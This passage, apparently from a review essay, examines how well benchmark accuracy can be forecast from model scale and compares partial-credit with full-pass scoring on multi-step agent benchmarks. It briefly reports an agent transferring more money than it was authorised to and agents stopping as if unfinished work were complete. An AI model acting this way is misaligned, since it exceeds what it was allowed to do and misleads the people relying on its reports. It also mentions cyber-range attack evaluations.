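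Wei described an experiment that would show whether anyone can predict when a rise in accuracy begins, and how precisely. A forecaster would measure the loss and accuracy of many small models, extrapolate the loss to a large one, convert that loss into a predicted accuracy, and compare the prediction with the large model's real score. Training more models of intermediate size would not settle the question. Wei argued that even if the curve turned out to be smooth up close, it would still be flat below some size, and nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part.

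Most forecasts published since then start from models whose accuracy has already begun to rise. Predicting the rest of the rise is easier than predicting when it will start, and there is much better evidence that it can be done.

### Where multiple-choice scores lose their trend

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores stop following scale. An evaluator gets from a model's probabilities to its accuracy in four steps:

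1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option.
2. Convert it into a probability, which is the option's share of everything the model could have written.
3. Divide that probability by the total for all the listed options, so that the options' shares add up to 1. This is called renormalising.
4. Mark the answer right if the correct option has the largest share.

The researchers used five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. The second step can't change the models' order, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Renormalising reduced the share of questions above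 0.75 to about 40%, and picking the highest-scoring option reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Renormalising weakens the forecast so much because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. In the table's invented four-option question, the larger model gives the correct option more probability than the smaller model does but still answers incorrectly.

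| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 6% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 1.5%, 1%, 0.5% | 9%, 3%, 2% |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.9 | −2.8 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 30% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The correct option became three times as probable, but one wrong option became six times as probable. This can happen if a model learns what kind of phrase would answer a question before it learns which phrase is true. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute increased. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

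The Brier score does not fix this. With more than two options, it adds up the squared errors on all of them, including the wrong ones, and in the example it gets worse along with the answer. In the real data, switching from the correct option's share to the Brier score barely changed the correlations. A continuous score removes the jump at the last step, but it can't restore a trend that renormalising has already obscured.

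Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these shifts don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. On a four-option question, a model is always right if the correct option's share of the probability is above 50% and always wrong if it is below 25%. In between, whether the model is right depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether such trends would be regular enough to extrapolate.

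Part of the drop at the fourth step comes from how the researchers measured it. Even if a question's answer changes only once from wrong to right, at a perfectly predictable point, the rank correlation between compute and a score of 0 or 1 can't exceed about 0.87, and it is above 0.75 only if the change falls among the middle half of the models. This limit doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because the options' shares still vary continuously. These correlations are for single questions, and the researchers did not try to forecast a benchmark's average score.

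### Tipping points and opposite trends

Wrong options can make a trend noisy, but noise alone would not keep a score at chance and then make it climb. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the 2024 study in which performance on MMLU and C-Eval jumped even under the Brier score, shows more fully where this happens. Its researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve datasets.

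On eight of the datasets, which covered trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them), it stayed at the level of random guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The researchers tried continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, so a smoother score might still show earlier progress on the word problems.

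The Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval improved before the loss fell to the tipping point of 2.2, but until then it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question. A model can improve to 0.75 by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning anything about which answers are right, so this early improvement is a poor basis for forecasting accuracy.

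Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. So if one model has passed the tipping point, its developer can estimate when another model trained on the same data will pass it. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* offers no way to find the tipping point in advance. The researchers trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the four hard datasets. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this training text and tokenizer, because losses on different text are not comparable.

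Scores on RACE, a reading test, rose smoothly even though its multiple-choice exam questions are much like MMLU's, so question format does not explain the difference. The researchers suspect that difficulty matters, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from school and university courses.

Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which they sorted by difficulty into ten groups. Among smaller models, the average score stayed flat because scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions as models grew. For example, if the score on the easier half of a test rises from 40% to 44% while the score on the harder half falls from 20% to 16%, the average stays at 30%. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions stopped declining and started to rise again. Wu and Lo found similar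 patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks.

Wu and Lo think scores on hard questions fall at first because models learn an easier task that leads them to wrong answers. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse on a question like this than one that guesses.

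Wu and Lo compare the temporary decline on easy questions with double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. They defined a question's difficulty by how well the smaller models did on it, so the easy group includes questions on which those models did well by chance. Their example of an easy question asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models favoured the correct answer, 90%, but it was also the first and highest option. If small models tend to favour such options and larger ones do not, scores on these questions will fall for a while as models grow, even though the larger models have learned more.

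To make a forecast from these trends, Wu and Lo fitted a curve with three constants to the scores on hard questions and one with six to the scores on easy questions. A six-constant curve of this kind turns steeply up or down beyond the data, so the predicted rise may come as much from the type of curve as from the models' scores.

### Forecasting in two stages or directly

Developers often forecast accuracy in two stages, much as Wei proposed. They extrapolate a proxy score from training compute, then convert that score into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3, for which Meta extrapolated the log-likelihood of the correct option and converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

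Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that an error in the first stage grows in the second. They leave out the proxy and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. The formula has the same form as the one for exact match on a long answer, with compute in place of model size. If a benchmark's accuracy is 20% at some amount of compute and 40% at ten times as much, those two points determine both constants and therefore the rest of the curve.

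| Training compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

Guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right, so the researchers first rescale accuracy to make chance equal 0 and a perfect score equal 1. With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 0.2.

The researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For the main forecast, they fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 2.0 percentage points.

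| Benchmark | Kind of question | Average error, percentage points | Error as a share of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Science, multiple choice | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a description continues | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, exact match | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Word problems, exact match | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| HumanEval | Programming, one attempt | 1.7 | 5.1% |
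| LBPP | Programming, one attempt | 1.5 | 13.4% |

The largest error in percentage points was on GSM8K. The error on LBPP looks small in percentage points because the models solved few of its problems, but it was the largest as a share of the true score.

Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula's direct forecasts with two-stage forecasts that used log-likelihood as the proxy. The direct forecasts were off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 for two-stage forecasts with a straight-line link and 4.7 for those with an S-shaped one. Krajewski and colleagues describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the direct method match the results for only five multiple-choice benchmarks. The comparison therefore seems to leave out exact-match answers and programming, where the choice of proxy is less obvious.

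An S-shaped curve from almost any proxy, including the Brier score and the loss on general text, explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy among existing models, but forecasts for larger models still missed by several points. The direct method showed the same gap between fit and forecast on a smaller scale. A more flexible formula, which allows one bend in the curve, fitted the smaller models better, but its average forecast error over the twelve benchmarks was higher, at 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve.

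A benchmark's average can follow a regular trend even when single questions do not. This may be why the error on ARC Challenge is low even though most of its questions lose their correlation with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out that probability shifts among the wrong options don't cancel out, but their combined effect on the average can still vary smoothly with scale. A forecaster who needs only the benchmark score doesn't have to predict which questions the next model will get right.

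These results do not show that anyone can forecast a rise while scores are still near chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, where the rise had already begun, because lower scores varied too much. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. In the example above, the formula implies a success rate of 0.7% where an ordinary test might show zero. An evaluator could look for such a rate by sampling many answers, as in PassUntil, but the main forecasts did not test whether the formula holds at rates that low.

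The forecasts also extrapolate over a modest range of compute, so a forecaster could do well with the wrong formula. In the example, increasing compute 6.7-fold from the 40% point raises the predicted accuracy to 56%. A straight line through the 20% and 40% points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives 57%.

A forecast may not hold if the training data changes. When the researchers trained models on C4, a collection of general web pages, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, the models stayed at chance on the programming and mathematics benchmarks. The formula still described eight other benchmarks well, but with refitted constants. The experiments also cover only pretraining, and later training to follow instructions or solve problems can change the scores.

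### Scoring models on expert solutions

A model's loss on general text is the same number whether the forecaster wants to predict its performance in chemistry or programming. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) designed proxies that depend on the task. They give a model a problem followed by a worked solution from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and record the model's prediction for each token of the solution. From these predictions they compute ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable and how spread out the model's probabilities were. They average each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare tokens, which produces 80 scores.

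As with the log-likelihood of a short answer, two models that both fail a problem can still get different scores.

Patel and colleagues first used the scores to rank 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave an average correlation of 0.36 with their real order. The best single score, chosen on four of the benchmarks and tested on the other two, gave 0.54. A combination of three scores gave 0.78, and a ranking method trained on all 80 scores gave 0.81.

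These results apply to new tasks more than to new models. In each trial, the researchers trained the ranking method on 60% of the models but then ranked all 18, so the method had already learned from most of the models it was ranking. A correct ranking also doesn't show how many questions a model will answer correctly. The best of 18 models might solve 30% of the questions or 80%, and a developer deciding whether to release a product would need to know which.

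Some decisions require only a ranking. Patel and colleagues also tried to predict which of 25 text datasets would produce the best one-billion-parameter model. They trained very small models with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute and scored them on worked solutions. These scores ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Ranking the datasets equally well by the small models' benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute, because accuracy at that size is mostly noise. However, the researchers picked the best of the 80 scores after seeing the results, so the first score a developer tries might rank datasets less accurately.

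To forecast accuracy itself, they used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers have published many intermediate versions. They fitted curves to versions from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the accuracy of the final version, at 1.4 million steps, which had used about 18 times as much compute. They compared curves based on their own scores, loss on web text, and compute. The table gives some of the prediction errors in percentage points.

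| Benchmark | Scores on worked solutions | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new scores' average error was less than half that of either alternative, over a longer range than in Apple's main test. But they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call their results on the other five comparable, which overstates how well the new scores did on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Each benchmark error also comes from a single prediction about one final model, so luck may partly explain an error of 0.1 points or the zero error for compute on OpenBookQA.

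All these predictions concern a single training run, so they don't show that a curve fitted to small models would work for a large one. All ten benchmarks are standard multiple-choice tests, and the researchers did not test tasks in which an AI agent has to act over many steps. On the six difficult sets, where the case for a proxy is strongest, they extrapolated their proxy scores to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each score's range, but they did not forecast accuracy.

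### How often a simple law fits

Studies that propose a forecasting method usually report benchmarks on which it works reasonably well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such benchmarks are. They reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance improves regularly as the loss on general text falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether performance on each task followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

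Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted closely. On the other 28, performance was too noisy, showed no trend, got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some of these 28 tasks were well-known benchmarks.

Even a good fit may depend on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, both large collections of text. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to reach good performance sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models seemed to be ahead, even though the models and their answers were the same.

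Some irregular curves may reflect the experiment more than the task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in another group's data. The two groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal one.

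The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit a straight line when the predictor is loss on general text, which Patel and colleagues also found to be a poor guide. A task with a sudden rise fails this test even if another formula or proxy would predict it, so 39% is not the share of tasks that can be forecast. Apple's study used twelve popular benchmarks and one training method, and it left out models close to chance. Krajewski and colleagues themselves warn that tasks with thresholds, or with a mixture of question types, can produce steps and reversals. Their low errors are compatible with the 39% figure, but a forecaster starting on a new benchmark doesn't know in advance whether its scores will be predictable.

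Forecasts also depend on how well researchers train the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied this for pretraining loss, which many two-stage forecasts predict first. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on larger models, with up to 268 million. Training a model requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, the researchers could not recover a usable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

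Small models need a search over settings because few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tunes every size equally little, the smallest models will tend to look worse than they could. The fitted curve may then fall too steeply and predict too low a loss for larger models.

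Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, even with careful tuning. They treat numerical forecasts with caution and recommend using small models mainly to learn how a design behaves as it grows. They cite earlier evidence that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same capabilities, which lets a researcher compare two designs without knowing what either will be able to do at a larger scale. In their reading of the literature, choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity in task scores.

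### Tasks on which forecasters have met the challenge

On standard multiple-choice benchmarks where smaller models already beat chance, researchers now have the kind of evidence that Wei could not find in 2023. Two-stage forecasts in the Apple study missed by less than 5 points on average, and forecasts from scores on worked solutions missed by 2.4 points. An error of 5 points matters little when the question is whether a model will answer half the questions correctly or nearly all of them, but it can reverse the ranking of two competing models.

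The best forecasts of accuracy on short exact-match answers and programs do not use partial credit for near misses. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy from compute, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from how often smaller models passed. Both forecasts are useful to a developer, but neither shows that partial credit helps predict full correctness. The edit-distance results on arithmetic and word unscrambling do not show this either.

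The evidence that smoother scores can forecast accuracy is weakest when accuracy is still flat. Wu and Lo came closest to the experiment Wei described. They predicted the rise in MMLU accuracy from models below it, but they needed the accuracy curve to decide where the rise began. Hu and colleagues forecast very low success rates, but only for a slightly larger model, and OpenAI left out every problem that at least one of its smaller models had never solved.

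## Partial credit in multi-step agent tasks

Most of the forecasts above concern single answers or short programs. An AI agent that files an expense claim or settles a loan may take hundreds of actions, and it can get most of them right without finishing the job. Evaluators therefore often publish two scores for the same attempts, one that gives partial credit and one that counts only complete successes. The two scores can differ by more than 40 percentage points and sometimes rank models differently.

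### How an evaluator grades an attempt

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must read the guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges, fill in a form on an old website and ask the user about an inconsistency.

To grade an attempt, the evaluator runs a list of checks, such as whether a submitted claim shows the right amount. OSWorld 2.0 averages about 27 checks per task. The checks apply to the final state of the files and websites, so the agent can reach that state in any way.

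*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications and also checks steps along the way. One task has two checks on actions (reading a chat history and typing a file name) and two on outcomes (the file exists and gives a meeting's new date). Like the milestones described earlier, checks on actions can deny credit to an agent that takes another route. To reduce this risk, a language model reads the record of the attempt when simpler checks fail, unless the expected result is unambiguous.

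Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, give formulas for the two usual scores. If an attempt has n checks, each with a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, then

partial credit = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

full pass = 1 if every required check passes, otherwise 0

The evaluator averages each score over all tasks. The average of the second is the full-pass rate.

With no further rules, partial credit is a linear metric and the full pass is a threshold metric.

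### Rules that change the score of the same attempt

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier, and the evaluator gives equal weight to ten checks. The agent should find the invoice, find the contract, calculate the amount due, request approval, wait for approval, pay the right amount, pay it into the right account, update the accounts, file the receipt and inform the supplier. The agent does everything except wait for approval.

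A plain average gives this attempt 0.9. In WebArena-Pro, a check that depends on a failed check also counts as failed. Here the payment depends on approval and the last three checks depend on the payment, so the agent keeps credit only for the first four and scores 0.4. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks, makes some requirements mandatory, and failing any of them reduces the score to zero.

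| The one thing the agent failed to do | Plain average | With prerequisites | With mandatory approval | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| Inform the supplier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |

Making some checks prerequisites for others doesn't affect the full-pass rate, because one failed check already prevents a full pass, but it does make partial credit less linear. Suppose an agent has the same independent chance of passing each of ten checks, and the evaluator grades it with and without a rule that each check depends on the one before.

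| Chance of passing each check | Plain average | Average with prerequisites | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 60% |

Mandatory checks can give very different mistakes the same score. In one Bank-World attempt that scored zero, an agent transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. Five other attempts also scored zero when an agent repaid a loan with the correct amount, which was $20.47 less than the sum it had approval for.

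*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) groups its checks into larger units. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. One task, a school presentation on the history of video games, has 22 checks in four groups: the title slide (6), the content slides (8), the summary (4) and the images (4).

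An agent that misses one check in each group passes 82% of the checks but completes none of the groups. If it misses all four image checks instead, it still passes 82% but completes three of the four groups. Gill and colleagues report full success and three measures of partial success for the same attempts. The best agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3% of the tasks, but its partial scores ranged from about 35% to about 70%.

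Weights can also change which agent ranks higher. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) divides each task into three to six subtasks, weights them by importance, and calls the weighted average the graceful degradation score. In one task, an agent has to repair a program that sends too many queries to a database. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

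An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60. A second agent that finds the cause and changes nothing scores 0.45, if untouched data counts as intact. If the weights were instead 0.15 for reducing the queries and 0.40 for keeping the data intact, the first agent would score 0.40 and the second 0.65. The database's owner would probably prefer the second agent, but the formula doesn't determine which weights are right.

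The full-pass rate depends on how many requirements the evaluator includes, but not on their weights. For the agent in the table with a 95% chance of passing each check, the rate would fall from 60% with ten checks to 25% with 27. A minor formatting requirement also counts as much as the main result.

### Benchmarks on which the two scores disagree

Lai and colleagues tested seven models on 362 tasks in which an agent manages calendars, messages and task lists by typing commands. Each task starts with some work already done, some of which may be out of date or wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that every full pass earns 100% partial credit.

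| Model | Full-pass rate | Average partial credit | Average partial credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 78.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 74.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 80.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 82.4% | 70% |
| o3 | 39.5% | 80.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 78.8% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 74.0% | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex came fourth on full passes but earned the most partial credit, because it got further on the tasks it failed. Lai and colleagues conclude that many failures were near misses rather than early breakdowns. The averages are consistent with this, but an average of 70% could also come from many nearly complete attempts and a smaller number that achieved nothing.

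One near miss shows why partial credit needs care. A release plan contains an outdated task, and the agent has to retire it, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event. Many models identified the outdated task and tried to replace it, but left the change half finished. Some stopped as if the work were complete. No model fully passed more than 17.4% of tasks of this kind. An agent that adds the new task without retiring the old one earns some credit, but it leaves two conflicting instructions in the plan, which may be worse than leaving the plan alone.

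Bank-World also shows different rankings. Rupawalla tested four models on 25 single-turn tasks, in which the user gives one set of instructions, and 25 multi-turn tasks, in which a simulated employee supplies information and changes the instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, making 200 attempts in each setting.

| Model | Single-turn: mean score | Single-turn: full passes | Multi-turn: mean score | Multi-turn: full passes |
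|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 42.5% |

On the multi-turn tasks, Gemini had a higher mean score than Sol but fewer full passes. Gemini earned partial credit in 31 attempts and Sol in 3.

Partial credit was rare in Bank-World. Of 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 passed fully and 130 scored in between. The published means imply that those 130 averaged about 0.93. Because of the mandatory requirements, attempts usually earned either zero or nearly full credit or better, so the mean score works much like another threshold metric with a slightly lower cutoff.

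For the scores in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the criteria that a program could not check. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same multi-turn attempts, Gemini took the lead in mean score from Opus, 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the highest full-pass rate with either judge.

This is weak evidence that full passes are the more stable measure. The lead of 0.005 is equivalent to one full pass in 200 attempts, and with Sol as judge, Opus had only three more full passes than the next model. Rupawalla found the multi-turn differences inconclusive on both scores.

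Evaluators can learn something about failures without partial credit by comparing full-pass rates on different kinds of task. In WebArena-Pro, the two best systems, based on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both fully passed 62.3% of tasks. The Sol system did slightly better on tasks within one application (67.2% against 65.7%), while the Opus system did better on tasks across several (55.2% against 52.1%). Kerboua and colleagues use the full-pass rate as their main score and report the share of criteria passed separately.

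### Why 20.6% and 72.6% are not comparable

The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the new model. A reader who saw only these numbers might think agents had become more than three times as good at finishing such tasks.

According to OpenAI's results table, the Opus 4.8 agent's 20.6% is a full-pass rate, while the 72.6% it is compared with is average partial credit. The Opus 4.8 agent's average partial credit was 54.8%, so the gain on the same metric is about 18 points rather than the apparent 52.

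Even the 18-point gain doesn't come from the same test. OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. According to *RSIAgent* (2026), which used the same release, this subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. *RSIAgent* also counts a task whose setup failed as zero, which can lower either score by up to 1.2 points. OpenAI's comparison is more informative because it also includes partial-credit scores on the offline subset for GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (70.2%).

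OpenAI's page does not give Astra's full-pass rate, and nobody can calculate it from the 72.6%. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists an agent called Simular Sai with 73.0% partial credit and a full-pass rate of 28.25%. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and a full-pass rate of 41.7%, but on modified tasks with modified grading. Both results, which the developers reported themselves, show that a partial score in the seventies can accompany quite different full-pass rates.

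Websites that track the same benchmark use different headline scores. Epoch AI charts the full-pass rate, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial credit because full-pass rates are so low.

The choice also matters for comparisons within the original paper. These results come from three of its agents that could issue several commands at once and two that issued one at a time.

| Agent | Commands at a time | Full-pass rate | Average partial credit |
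|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |

The two Claude models had almost identical partial-credit scores when limited to one command at a time, but the newer one completed a third more tasks. When models could issue several commands at a time, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial-credit score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

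*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion. Its figures don't fit this conclusion well. The best Opus 4.8 agent produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial credit was only about 1.1 times as high, while its full-pass rate was more than 1.5 times as high. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of computation, because the models differ.

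### What the separate checks reveal

Partial credit is most informative when every agent has a full-pass rate near zero. None of the plotted models completed any of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, but their partial scores remained high. Khanal and colleagues use their partial-credit score as the main measure in such cases because it distinguishes an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks from an agent that completes one.

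The effect of task length on the score depended on the type of work. Across ten open models, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks that take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

The results of individual checks are often more informative than their average. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to settle the sale of a truck, divide the remaining money correctly and tell the customer truthfully whether the bank had released its claim on the vehicle.

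| Model | Correct division of money | Accurate report on the vehicle | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Opus and Sol had opposite weaknesses that would need different fixes. Across all single-turn tasks, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of those attempts. A developer who saw only the full-pass rate could not tell these failures from mistakes in the main decision.

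A developer can also record where an attempt went wrong without awarding points, so nobody has to decide what share of the task each stage is worth. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the stage at which a robot's failed attempt first broke down and classifies the cause as faulty reasoning, faulty movement or a failure to combine the two.

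### Easy checks and unusable work

Easy checks raise partial scores and reduce the differences between agents' scores. Suppose half the checks on a task are easy ones that every agent passes, such as opening the right file. If one agent passes 20% of the harder checks and another passes 60%, their overall scores are 60% and 80%. The second agent passes three times as many of the harder checks, but its overall score is only a third higher.

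OSWorld 2.0 tried to prevent this by reviewing whether each check represented meaningful progress. Agents did not always earn credit. In an analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 31% and MiniMax M3 on 45%. Those figures don't show how difficult the remaining checks were, but an evaluator could show this by publishing the pass rate for each check and the score of an agent that does nothing.

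Work that earns a high partial score may also be unusable. Gill and colleagues found that mistakes in layout and images made documents and presentations unusable even when agents had passed more than half of the other checks. As with the unfinished freelance projects discussed earlier, the value of such work depends on the cost of repairing it.

The full-pass rate has a different weakness, because grading errors accumulate across checks. An expert who reviewed 100 decisions by the KNOWS grading programs agreed with 82 of them. If a program wrongly failed 3% of correct items, independently, a perfect presentation with 22 checks would get a full pass only about half the time, while its partial credit would average 97%. Gill and colleagues tested their programs on correct work made by people, which should have removed many such errors, but the full-pass rate of under 3% may still be somewhat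 too low.

Partial credit is therefore better suited to comparing failed attempts than to estimating how much finished work an agent will deliver. Such comparisons require agents to face the same tasks, checks and weights, and a small lead means little if reasonable changes to the weights would reverse it. If the user needs a completed claim or an authorised payment, the full-pass rate more closely measures what they need.

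### Whether partial progress predicts completion

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

The number of complete attacks gave little warning of this result, while the average of 16 steps showed that models were already getting far into the task. But a forecaster could not have predicted from that average how often the next model would finish. Even for Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps is compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 50%.

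If an attempt ends at the first failed step and every step is equally hard, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a completion rate of about 22%. Increasing the success rate per step to 96.3% would raise the completion rate to 30%, the rate observed for Mythos Preview, but the average only to about 18 steps.

But the steps differ in difficulty, so the real relationship could be very different. If the first 16 steps were easy for Opus 4.6 and the seventeenth almost impossible, its average would also be 16, but its completion rate would be close to zero. A later model that could get past the seventeenth step might then finish most of its attempts or get stuck on the eighteenth, and Opus 4.6's average would be the same in both cases.

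To forecast completion, the institute would need to know how likely the new model is to succeed at each later step. It can't learn this from attempts that stop earlier. Starting a model partway through, as in the milestone method, could provide some of this information, although the model's success rate from a prepared starting point may differ from its rate in a full attempt.

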